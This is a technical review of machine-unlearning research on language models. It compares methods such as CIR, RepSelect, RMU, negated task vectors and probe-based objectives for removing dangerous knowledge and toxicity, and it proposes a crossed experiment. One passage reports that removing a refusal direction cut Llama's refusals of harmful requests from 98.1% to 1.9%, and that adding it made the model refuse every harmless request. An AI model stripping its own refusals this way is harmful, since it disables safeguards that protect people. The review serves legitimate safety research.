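Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP questions that the model could answer better than chance, 144 in biology and 203 in cybersecurity. They wrote three short sentences for each question as the forget set. They stopped unlearning when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The best competing method lowered accuracy by only one percentage point under that limit, so they raised the limit to 3% for the competing methods. They then retrained each model for 100 passes over some of the facts and tested it on others.

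After retraining, CIR still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology, and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are so large partly because the other methods barely reduced accuracy, and the test used only two or three dozen questions per subject. Sondej and Yang also give some absolute figures, which are easier to interpret. Without any training on retain data, accuracy after retraining was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, on questions where guessing gives 25%. Training on retain data improved these results.

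To find out when forgetting lasts, researchers ran 50 variants of CIR on the cybersecurity questions. In each run, they recorded the model's accuracy when its loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Afterwards, they retrained every model in the same way. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost after the 0.1% point, but none of the accuracy lost before it.

This fits the idea that retraining repairs shared representations, but other explanations are possible. The forgetting that lasted also came first in every run, and later work by the same researchers found that early updates generally survive retraining better than late ones. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest limit at which the pattern held, so it may differ for another model or method.

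### What this would do to a tendency

CIR assumes that common representations are irrelevant. Sondej and Yang say this assumption works for knowledge, because the representations of a particular fact are rare. But the representations behind tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking may be common across many texts, and Sondej and Yang leave the choice of which to remove in that case to future work.

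The problem could be worse than that, because CIR finds its common directions in the forget set itself. Suppose the forget set consists of two insults with activations $(3, 2, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 2, 0, 1)$. The first number stands for ordinary English, the second for hostility, and the last two for what each insult is about. Their average is $(3, 2, 0.5, 0.5)$. Removing the average from the first insult leaves $(0, 0, 0.5, -0.5)$, which has no hostility component. We would therefore expect CIR to make the model worse at producing these particular insults but leave it just as hostile.

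Finding the common directions in polite text would avoid this. Removing the ordinary-English component from the first insult leaves $(0, 2, 1, 0)$, so the update can still act on hostility. But this method wouldn't help with a habit such as formality, which is also common in ordinary text.

In a comment on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, one of the researchers reports the first trial of a technique of this kind, which aimed to remove a model's tendency to make threats. The technique harmed the model's general language much less than the baseline did, but retraining still brought the threats back.

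Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested RepSelect, a successor to CIR, on both kinds of target. RepSelect finds the common directions from the update itself, and weakens up to 512 of them instead of removing a few dozen completely. It starts by training a small temporary add-on to the model on the forget set, so that a behaviour the model normally holds back becomes active enough to unlearn. They used three models and five forget sets: dangerous biology, cybersecurity, facts about famous people, advice on abusing animals, and sycophancy (the habit of flattering and agreeing with users).

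In all 15 combinations, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers after retraining at least four times as much as the best of five other methods. The prediction therefore fails in its strong form, since RepSelect still reduced a tendency despite weakening the common directions. But the reduction was much smaller for animal abuse than for biology. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability per token of the right answers in biology was 3.8% after unlearning and retraining, compared with 16.8% for the original model after the same retraining. For animal abuse, the reduction was only about 13% of the original probability.

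Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions in token probability compound over a long answer. If each token's probability falls by 13%, the probability of a particular 50-token answer falls to about 0.1% of what it was. That is reassuring for a fact, which the model has to state correctly, but less so for abuse, because the model can give equally cruel advice in other words. Unlearning lowered the probability of the abusive answers in Llama from 15.6% to 12.8%. Retraining then raised it to 17.8%, above the original 15.6%, though some of that rise would come from the retraining examples themselves.

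Further experiments support part of the prediction. In Qwen3.5-9B, confining updates to the more common directions seemed to remove more of the animal abuse at first than confining them to less common ones, but retraining also restored more of it. This suggests that some of the tendency lies in the common directions, where forgetting is hard to make permanent.

The text used to find the common directions also mattered. In a version that weakens common directions more strongly, using retain data instead of the forget set improved results for both tendencies in all three models, but made hardly any difference for dangerous biology or cybersecurity. This would be expected if the forget set's common directions include the tendency itself. But using retain data also helped with facts about famous people, reducing the probability remaining after retraining in Qwen from 37.5% to 23.8%, so something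 else must also be involved.

There is a mathematical reason to prefer retain data. If $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of activations and gradients on that data, the update that forgets most for a given amount of damage is approximately proportional to

$$\Sigma_g^{-1}\,\nabla_W L\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

where $\nabla_W L$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss. ROME's factor $C^{-1}$ does much the same job when it steers an edit away from neurons that ordinary text uses heavily. The principle is the same for facts and tendencies, even though the amount of overlap may differ.

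Tendencies also have the advantage that a few examples can be enough to reduce them. With RepSelect, 10 of the 371 available examples of animal abuse were enough for more than half of the largest reduction it achieved, and 90 were enough for all of it. A company may therefore not need thousands of insults to make a chatbot less rude, but to remove a person's address it needs that specific address, which it can't work out from other people's.

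### Models with more or less overlap

Experiments with CIR and RepSelect change the unlearning method, so they can't isolate the effect of overlap inside the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods the same and changed the model. They trained six small models (254 million parameters each) on English Wikipedia, then tried to remove their knowledge of biology.

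To reduce the overlap, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these parts, and the researchers switched them off for a tenth of the other articles so that the model learned to work without them. They used this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. Three measures confirmed that the models' representations of biology and other subjects moved further apart as this share of training grew, most of all between 40% and 60%. The reserved parts stayed in the models, and the unlearning methods received no information about them.

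Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. WDR, one of the three methods they used, trains on retain data while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The table shows how much greater the damage was in the most entangled model than in the least entangled ones:

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
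|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear pattern |
| WDR | 1.3 times, within the margin of error | Slightly greater, within the margin of error |

The study is good evidence that overlap contributes to the damage, at least for knowledge in small models. But the training procedure also concentrated biology knowledge in a few heads and neurons, so part of the benefit might come from where the knowledge was stored. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the models may have changed along with the overlap. They didn't retrain the models after unlearning, so the study doesn't show whether less overlap also makes forgetting last.

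They also had labels for every article's subject, which would be harder to provide for insults.

The way training text presents a fact can also make it harder to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people. Some models learned each fact from its own sentence, while others learned from paragraphs that summarised a person's life. Removing one fact and keeping the others was much harder when they had appeared in the same paragraph. Training on several paraphrases of each fact made it easier to remove later. On this evidence, the woman's address would be harder to remove without losing other facts if the model had learned it from a short biography than from a plain list of addresses. But pretraining might work differently from fine-tuning.

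### Adding toxic text to reduce toxicity

Developers could also reduce the overlap by giving the model more examples of what they want to control. Li and colleagues tested the idea in a tiny transformer before they trained Olmo-1B on text from 4chan. The tiny model had to represent 12 patterns in a residual stream with four dimensions, so their directions had to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for pattern $i$, scaled to length one, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other pattern:

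$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the other patterns. As the researchers added examples of the rare patterns, their entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

In Olmo-1B, toxicity probes on the attention heads were about one percentage point more accurate on average when the training data included one part 4chan text to four parts clean text, and more heads had unusually accurate probes. The experiment didn't measure entanglement directly, and these results are only indirect evidence about it, because a probe can be accurate even if its direction overlaps with others.

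The effect on the models' behaviour was clearer. The table compares a model trained on clean text with one trained on the best mixture, which was 10% 4chan. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about demographic groups, and both toxicity scores run from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
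| With 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| With 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

With weak steering or DPO, the 4chan model was less toxic than the other model on both tests, with nearly the same damage to its general language. With stronger steering, when the two models are matched by their loss on ordinary text (fifth and sixth rows), the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

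Experiments by Li and colleagues show that toxic training data makes toxicity easier to suppress, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that it makes toxicity easier to remove. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and DPO left the toxic value vectors in GPT2-medium almost intact. Li and colleagues didn't retrain the treated models to see whether the toxicity came back.

For dangerous knowledge, leaving the data out of training seems to work better than unlearning it afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, and their unrelated abilities didn't noticeably suffer. But they could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it.

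O'Brien and colleagues measured how well models trained without certain facts resist learning them later, while Li and colleagues measured how easily a tendency can be suppressed. Because the measurements differ, the two results don't establish that developers should filter out dangerous facts and keep toxic text. A model that has seen no 4chan text might be harder to steer away from toxicity but also slower to become toxic when retrained. A company that publishes its weights would need to know both. Retraining the clean and 4chan versions of Olmo-1B on the same insults would take little compute and show whether the clean one becomes toxic more slowly.

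## Experiments that unlearn both knowledge and toxicity

The third step of the argument for separate methods depends on whether a method that unlearns facts fails on tendencies, or vice versa. Testing this requires trying the same methods on both, which few researchers have done.

### One recipe for several harms

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used a single recipe on three targets: harmful answers, the text of the first Harry Potter book, and wrong answers to misleading questions. Each training step changes the weights $\theta$ by

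$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{random}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{normal}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ is the gradient ascent loss. $L_{\text{random}}$ trains the model to answer the unwanted prompts with unrelated text, $L_{\text{normal}}$ keeps its predictions on ordinary prompts close to the original model's, and the three $\epsilon$ values set how much each loss counts. These are the results for Llama 2 7B on prompts outside the forget set:

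| Unwanted output | Before | Without the random answers | With the random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |
| Harry Potter text | 81% | 0% | 1% |
| Wrong answers to misleading questions | 45.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The method seems to work on a passage of text as well as on a tendency. But the unlearned models mostly answered with blank space or nonsense, and on the Harry Potter prompts they repeated a single text character. Yao and colleagues accept this because their forget sets contain only bad answers and don't show the model what to say instead.

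They also explain how the recipe could reduce wrong answers without teaching the model any right ones. The misleading questions look different from ordinary ones, so the model only has to recognize them and reply with nonsense. The same behavior could explain the other two results. If so, the recipe works on all three targets because it doesn't act on what makes them different.

A gentler method is to make the model worse and then reverse the change. To reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, first fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments. They then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights:

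$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\,\tau, \qquad \tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$$

The difference $\tau$ is the task vector, and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to subtract. Subtracting it reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent on toxic comments reduced toxic outputs to zero, but perplexity rose above $10^{10}$, so the model was useless.

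The two methods would be the same for a single small step of plain gradient training, since reversing a step that lowers a loss gives a step that raises it. Over many steps they give different results, because fine-tuning on toxic text stabilizes as the loss approaches a minimum, while gradient ascent has no minimum to approach.

Ilharco and colleagues also used negated task vectors to remove skills from image models, such as recognising traffic signs. In the largest model, average accuracy on eight such tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on a general image test fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. They didn't try to remove facts from a language model.

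Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, tried both RMU and negated task vectors on toxicity and on dangerous knowledge. They also introduced SPUNGE, which can be added to either method. It splits the forget set into parts, unlearns each part in a separate copy of the model and merges the copies. For toxicity they split the data by the group under attack, such as women or Muslims, and for knowledge they separated biology from cybersecurity. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr:

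| Method | Toxic outputs | Biology questions right | Cybersecurity questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 63.6% | 43.6% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 31.3% | 27.6% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 9.9% | 27.6% | 26.5% |
| Negated task vector | 5.7% | No figures | No figures |
| Negated task vector with SPUNGE | 3.9% | Not tried | Not tried |

RMU removed 84% of the model's advantage over guessing on the biology questions, where guessing would get 25% right. It removed only 29% of the toxic outputs, while the negated task vector removed 72%. In preliminary tests, Kadhe and colleagues couldn't get the task vector to remove dangerous knowledge without harming general performance.

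You'd expect this pattern if each target needs its own method, and I think it is the best evidence for the third step. But without figures for the failed tests, we can't tell how badly the task vector did. The forget sets might also explain the failure. Fine-tuning on biology papers probably makes a model better at scientific writing in general, so subtracting the change would remove some of that skill too.

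RMU may also reduce toxicity better than the table suggests, because Kadhe and colleagues used settings that RMU's inventors had chosen for unlearning dangerous knowledge. With Llama 2 7B, Kadhe and colleagues couldn't find any settings that gave satisfactory results on toxicity.

Negated task vectors don't always work on toxicity either. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that they failed to reduce toxicity effectively in Llama 2 7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge, whereas Kadhe and colleagues cut toxic outputs in the same model from 16.0% to 4.3%. In Kadhe and colleagues' experiment, the model's average score on ten general tests did not fall, but its score on one of them, school mathematics, fell from 15.0% to 8.1%. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* attributes the poor results of negation to a component that the toxic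 task vector shares with the vectors for unrelated tasks, and gets better results by removing that component first. CIR removes shared components for much the same reason when it unlearns facts.

### Two objectives for two targets

Atil and colleagues designed separate objectives for unlearning knowledge and toxicity because they disagree with Kadhe and colleagues, who treat the two as one problem. Both objectives have the usual form $L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$.

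For dangerous knowledge, they start from RMU but replace its squared distances with cosines:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_F}\left[\sum_{t \in x}\bigl(1 - \cos(M_{\text{updated}}(t),\, c\,u)\bigr)\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_R}\left[\sum_{t \in x}\bigl(1 - \cos(M_{\text{updated}}(t),\, M_{\text{frozen}}(t))\bigr)\right]$$

As in RMU, $u$ is a random direction, and $D_F$ and $D_R$ are the forget and retain data. The forget loss is zero when the activations on dangerous text point along $u$, whatever their length. The constant $c$ no longer matters as long as it is positive, because scaling a vector by a positive number doesn't change its cosine with another vector.

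The cosine version of RMU doesn't train the model to make activations longer, so it may lose something useful. According to *Beyond Forgetting*, RMU's inventors think the method might work because longer activations drown out the information in them, not because the activations move in any special direction.

Atil and colleagues also let the model learn $\alpha$ during training, because the best value varied greatly between models and datasets. They used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that tries different values and favours those that lower the total loss. The final values ranged from 0.41 for Olmo3-7B to 78 for Mistral-7B.

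The retain loss is never negative, so if the model's weights stay the same, lowering $\alpha$ can only reduce the total loss or leave it unchanged. A procedure that learns $\alpha$ by minimizing only the total loss could therefore lower it until retention no longer affects training. Atil and colleagues give no formula for the reward, so it isn't clear what prevents this.

For toxicity, they first train a probe at each of several layers to tell toxic text from harmless text. The forget loss uses the probes' weight vectors $w_i$:

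$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{toxic}}}\left[\sum_{i \in I}\left(M^{i}_{\text{updated}}(x_{\text{last}}) \cdot w_i\right)^2\right]$$

$M^{i}_{\text{updated}}(x_{\text{last}})$ is the activation vector at layer $i$ for the last token of a toxic sentence. The set $I$ contains nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model. The loss is zero when the activations are perpendicular to the probe's direction at all nine layers. The retain loss is the same as for unlearning knowledge.

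A representation perpendicular to a probe's direction isn't necessarily harmless. Suppose that harmless sentences average −4 along the direction and toxic ones average 2. Moving the toxic sentences to 0, where they are perpendicular to the direction, satisfies the loss. But a probe with its boundary at −1, halfway between the original averages, would still label them toxic. *LEACE* avoids this by making the two averages equal.

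The squared dot product also depends on the length of the activations. With a probe direction of $(0, 1)$, the activations $(3, 4)$ give a loss of 16 and the activations $(6, 8)$ give 64, although both point the same way. Atil and colleagues found that the loss usually started highest in late layers. They took this as a sign that toxicity is represented more strongly there, but longer activations in those layers would produce the same result.

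### Do the probe directions rotate?

Comparing the probes with each other supports using nine layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, especially among the early layers. Directions in the late layers were more alike. Atil and colleagues conclude that the direction of toxicity rotates as text passes through the model, so no single direction can represent it at every layer.

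Two layers can have a cosine below 0.5 and still be quite similar. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore mean that two layers are far more similar than expected by chance.

The probes might also differ when the direction that toxicity adds stays the same. A linear probe gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons. Roughly, its weight vector is

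$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$$

where $d$ is the difference between the average toxic and harmless activations and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group. Let $d$ be $(1, 1)$ in two layers. If the two dimensions have variances of 1 and 4 in one layer, the probe points along $(1, 0.25)$. If the variances are 4 and 1 in the other layer, it points along $(0.25, 1)$. The cosine between the probes is 0.47, but toxicity has not rotated at all.

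Comparing the differences in averages as well as the probes would show whether this matters. Training two probes on separate halves of the data at the same layer would also help. If the cosine similarity between them were only 0.6, much of the apparent rotation between layers would be noise.

Atil and colleagues found that the individual weights of the probe at layer 11 were spread fairly evenly around zero, from about −0.45 to 0.45, and that no small group of dimensions dominated. They infer that changing a single neuron is unlikely to be enough. That doesn't follow, because one neuron's value vector can have thousands of non-zero entries and still point along a direction like the probe's. In GPT2-medium, subtracting a single value vector lowered toxicity by a third.

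### What the two objectives achieved

In Atil and colleagues' experiments, the knowledge objective lowered toxicity by only 2–3%, while the toxicity objective lowered it by 6–24% (probably percentage points, judging by their other scores). This is their main evidence that unlearning knowledge and unlearning toxicity need different objectives.

To compare methods, they combine forgetting and retained ability in one score:

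$$S = \bar{U} \cdot \frac{R - 0.25}{0.75}$$

$R$ is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gets 25%. For toxicity, $\bar{U}$ is the share of outputs that aren't toxic. For dangerous knowledge, $\bar{U}$ is 1 when accuracy on WMDP is no better than guessing and 0 when every answer is right.

Take a model that gets 64% on MMLU and is toxic 30% of the time. It scores $0.7 \times 0.52 = 0.36$ before any unlearning. Even perfect unlearning would raise that only to 0.52, because the score also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If unlearning cut toxicity to 10% but also cut MMLU to 55%, the score would stay at 0.36. These are the scores for all four models:

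| Model | Target | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Atil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | Knowledge | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | Knowledge | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Toxicity | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
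| Qwen2.5-7B | Toxicity | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | Toxicity | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

(Adaptive RMU adjusts $c$ to the length of the activations.)

Llama scored 0.00 after training with the knowledge objective. Forgetting dangerous knowledge can't cause that by itself, because it raises the score. The model's MMLU accuracy must have dropped to about the level of guessing, so training had ruined the model. Adaptive RMU did the same to Mistral.

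Llama isn't an especially hard model for this kind of unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* used a method close to RMU on Llama-3-8B, a slightly earlier version. Accuracy fell from 58.7% to 34.0% on WMDP and from 63.8% to 62.7% on MMLU, which gives a score of about 0.44 by the formula above. Atil and colleagues' method failed, and RMU had no effect in their tests, probably more because of the settings than because of how Llama stores knowledge.

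RMU left toxicity scores about where they were, but it did the same to knowledge scores in three of the four models. Its failure on toxicity is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the two.

The toxicity objective raised the score most on Llama, by 0.09. The other gains were between 0.02 and 0.03, and Atil and colleagues report one score per model without estimating how much it would vary between runs. They describe the reductions in toxicity as strongest on Mistral and Llama, but Mistral's score rose by only 0.02, so its general knowledge must have fallen enough to cancel most of the benefit.

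The test may also favour Atil and colleagues' method, because they trained the probes on text from TRuST, a toxicity dataset, and scored the outputs with a classifier built from the same dataset. An objective that removes what TRuST labels as toxic has an advantage over RMU, which doesn't use those labels. MMLU also wouldn't show that a model had stopped writing sensible sentences if it could still answer multiple-choice questions. Kadhe and colleagues measured the perplexity of the outputs to check for this, but Atil and colleagues did not.

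The evidence for using several layers is stronger. In Llama, training against the probes in one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while using groups of three or more layers reduced it further on average. Groups that included middle and late layers tended to work best. These results match the algebraic prediction for a tendency that several layers contribute to.

But the loss is a sum over layers, so using nine layers can also produce much larger updates than using one. To separate the two effects, you could multiply the one-layer loss by nine and see whether it then works as well as the nine-layer loss. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number, which suggests that larger updates aren't the whole explanation.

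The toxicity objective might weaken the model's ability to recognise slurs, because it trains the model on complete toxic sentences, using probes that recognise toxic text. None of these tests would detect that, so a company that uses the same model to screen forum posts would want to check. Waldis and colleagues also found that models with a clearer internal record of a prompt's toxicity wrote less toxic text, so one might have expected erasing that record to make the text more toxic.

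### The missing result

There are two objectives and two targets, which makes four combinations. Atil and colleagues tested three:

| Objective | Dangerous knowledge | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, cosine loss | Better score in three of four models | 2–3% reduction |
| Probe directions in nine layers | Not tried | 6–24% reduction |

The case for using separate objectives for knowledge and toxicity requires the probe objective to be worse than the cosine objective at removing dangerous knowledge, and nobody has tested this. If the probe objective were better, a company could use it for both.

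Even if it did do worse, we wouldn't know why, because the two objectives differ in several ways at once:

| Feature | Knowledge objective | Toxicity objective |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the loss | One | Nine |
| Tokens | All | Last one only |
| Direction | Random | Learned by a probe |
| Goal | Point activations along it | Remove the component along it |
| Length of activations | Ignored | Affects the loss |

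Any of these could explain the difference in toxicity. The knowledge objective might work just as well with nine layers, and the random direction might not contribute to the difference.

The knowledge objective doesn't use the research on factual recall, either. In that research, the model looks up information at the subject's name and extracts the answer later. The objective instead moves the activations at every token of a biology text towards a random vector, so it could work without any account of where facts are in the model. Part of the case for a separate toxicity objective is that post-training changes some tendencies more than it changes facts, but the evidence cited from Du and colleagues is about refusal, not toxicity.

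WMDP is also an odd choice for contrasting facts with tendencies, because Triantafillou and colleagues put dangerous knowledge and dangerous behaviours in the same category. By that division, Atil and colleagues compared two versions of the same problem. The woman's address would have contrasted more sharply with toxicity.

### Partial answers from other studies

*Beyond Forgetting* supplies some of what is missing on the knowledge side. It tested random directions against directions learned by probes, and adding a direction against removing it, all while unlearning WMDP. Here are the results for Zephyr, with a probe for truthfulness supplying the learned direction:

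| Training goal | Dangerous questions right | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Add a random direction | 25.6% | 55.9% |
| Add the truthfulness direction | 28.2% | 54.9% |
| Remove a random direction | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| Remove the truthfulness direction | 32.9% | 52.0% |

Removing a learned direction can therefore lower dangerous knowledge substantially, which is a reason to expect Atil and colleagues' toxicity objective to have some effect on WMDP. However, removing the learned direction reduced general knowledge more than adding a random direction did. Removing a random direction does little because activations have hardly any component along it.

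The learned direction here has no particular connection with biology or cybersecurity. A probe trained to separate dangerous from harmless biology might do better. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) offers some support for this. Its method moves activations away from forget-set representations while the model runs, without changing any weights. In Zephyr, accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell by less than one point. The method only suppresses the knowledge, but the result shows that a directional method can affect knowledge as well as tendencies.

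Unlearning knowledge can also change a tendency, depending on the direction used. *Beyond Forgetting* tested a refusal direction in Llama-3-8B. Adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.8% to 100%, and removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. Both changes lowered accuracy on WMDP as intended, so a company that checked only WMDP could release a model that had lost almost all its refusals of harmful requests as well as its biology knowledge. With random directions, refusal rates on the same requests changed by at most one percentage point.

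The broadest comparison of methods across both kinds of target comes from Sondej and colleagues. Besides retraining the unlearned models, they tested whether five examples of the unwanted answers in the prompt could bring the rest back. The table shows how far each method reduced the unwanted answers under this test, relative to the original model:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | Qwen3.5-9B, biology | Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse |
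|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 24% | 90% | 42% | 75% |
| NPO | 1% | 28% | 32% | 45% |
| SimNPO | 71% | 85% | 40% | Rose by 22% |
| RMU | 43% | 11% | 55% | 94% |
| RepSelect | Over 99% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

RMU works on knowledge but fails on toxicity in Llama, and does the reverse in Qwen. SimNPO's results also reverse between the two models. Sondej and colleagues gave each method only five attempts to find good settings for this test, so some of the variation is probably luck. Even so, Atil and colleagues' finding about RMU might not hold for another tendency or model.

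RepSelect did best in all four columns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each kind of target needs its own method. But one part of it, a temporary add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, matters more for some targets than for others. Leaving it out made no difference for biology or cybersecurity but lost 14–66% of the benefit for animal abuse, flattery and facts about famous people.

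Sondej and colleagues explain that models show their knowledge of biology by default but mostly suppress harmful tendencies. This explanation fits animal abuse, but the results for facts about famous people, which are also knowledge, resemble those for the tendencies. Whether a model readily shows the target may be a better guide to choosing an unlearning method than whether the target is a fact.

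On Llama, retraining almost completely undid several older methods' suppression of animal abuse. Before retraining, these methods had suppressed it about as well as RepSelect, while NPO and RMU had hardly affected biology within the same limit on damage. The results from before retraining alone would therefore make tendencies look easier to unlearn than knowledge.

Atil and colleagues suggest that unlearning can weaken the directions behind toxicity, while DPO only bypasses them. However, they didn't retrain any of their models, and their results can't show whether their toxicity objective weakened those directions or just suppressed insults more effectively.

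### A crossed experiment

The cheapest next step would be to fill in the missing combination by training probes to separate dangerous from harmless biology and using them in the nine-layer objective. Let $E$ be how far an objective reduces a target, with $K$ for the knowledge objective and $T$ for the toxicity objective. Separate methods are worthwhile only if both of these hold:

$$E(K, \text{knowledge}) > E(T, \text{knowledge}), \qquad E(T, \text{toxicity}) > E(K, \text{toxicity})$$

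So far there is evidence only for the second.

To find the cause, researchers would have to vary four features independently: the number of layers (one or nine), the tokens (all or only the last), the direction (random or learned), and the operation (adding or removing the direction). All 16 resulting objectives should use the same distance measure and the same total weight on the forget loss, so that using nine layers doesn't make that loss stronger than using one. Removing a random direction should have almost no effect, so it is a useful control.

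Two targets aren't enough, because dangerous biology and toxicity are both broad. I'd add two narrow ones:

| | Fact | Tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One person's address | Insulting one invented group |
| Broad | Dangerous biology | Insulting anyone |

If one objective works best for unlearning both the address and the insults to the invented group, and another works best for both biology and insults in general, then the choice of method should depend on how broad the target is. If instead one objective works best for the address and biology, and another for both kinds of insults, then Atil and colleagues are right. The researchers would have to plant the address and the insults to the invented group in the model themselves. Because planted material can be easier to remove than what a model learned in pretraining, they should plant both in the same way and compare them mainly with each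 other.

Every objective should get the same number of tuning attempts on every target. Otherwise the experiment could repeat the problem with RMU, whose published settings suit knowledge. Training should stop once performance on ordinary text has fallen by a fixed amount, as in the experiments by Sondej and colleagues, because in a combined score a large fall in toxicity can offset a large loss of ability. To measure insults, the researchers should use a classifier that had no part in training the probes. They should also check that the model still writes sensible sentences and recognises slurs.

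Researchers should then retrain every model on examples kept out of both the forget set and the final test. One objective might outperform another on toxicity before retraining but do worse afterwards, as the older methods did on animal abuse.

Each of Atil and colleagues' runs took about an hour on up to four graphics cards. At that rate, testing 16 objectives on four targets, with three runs of each, would take about 192 hours, or eight days, for one model. Searching for good settings would multiply that several times, but the experiment would still take far less computation than training one of these 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from scratch.
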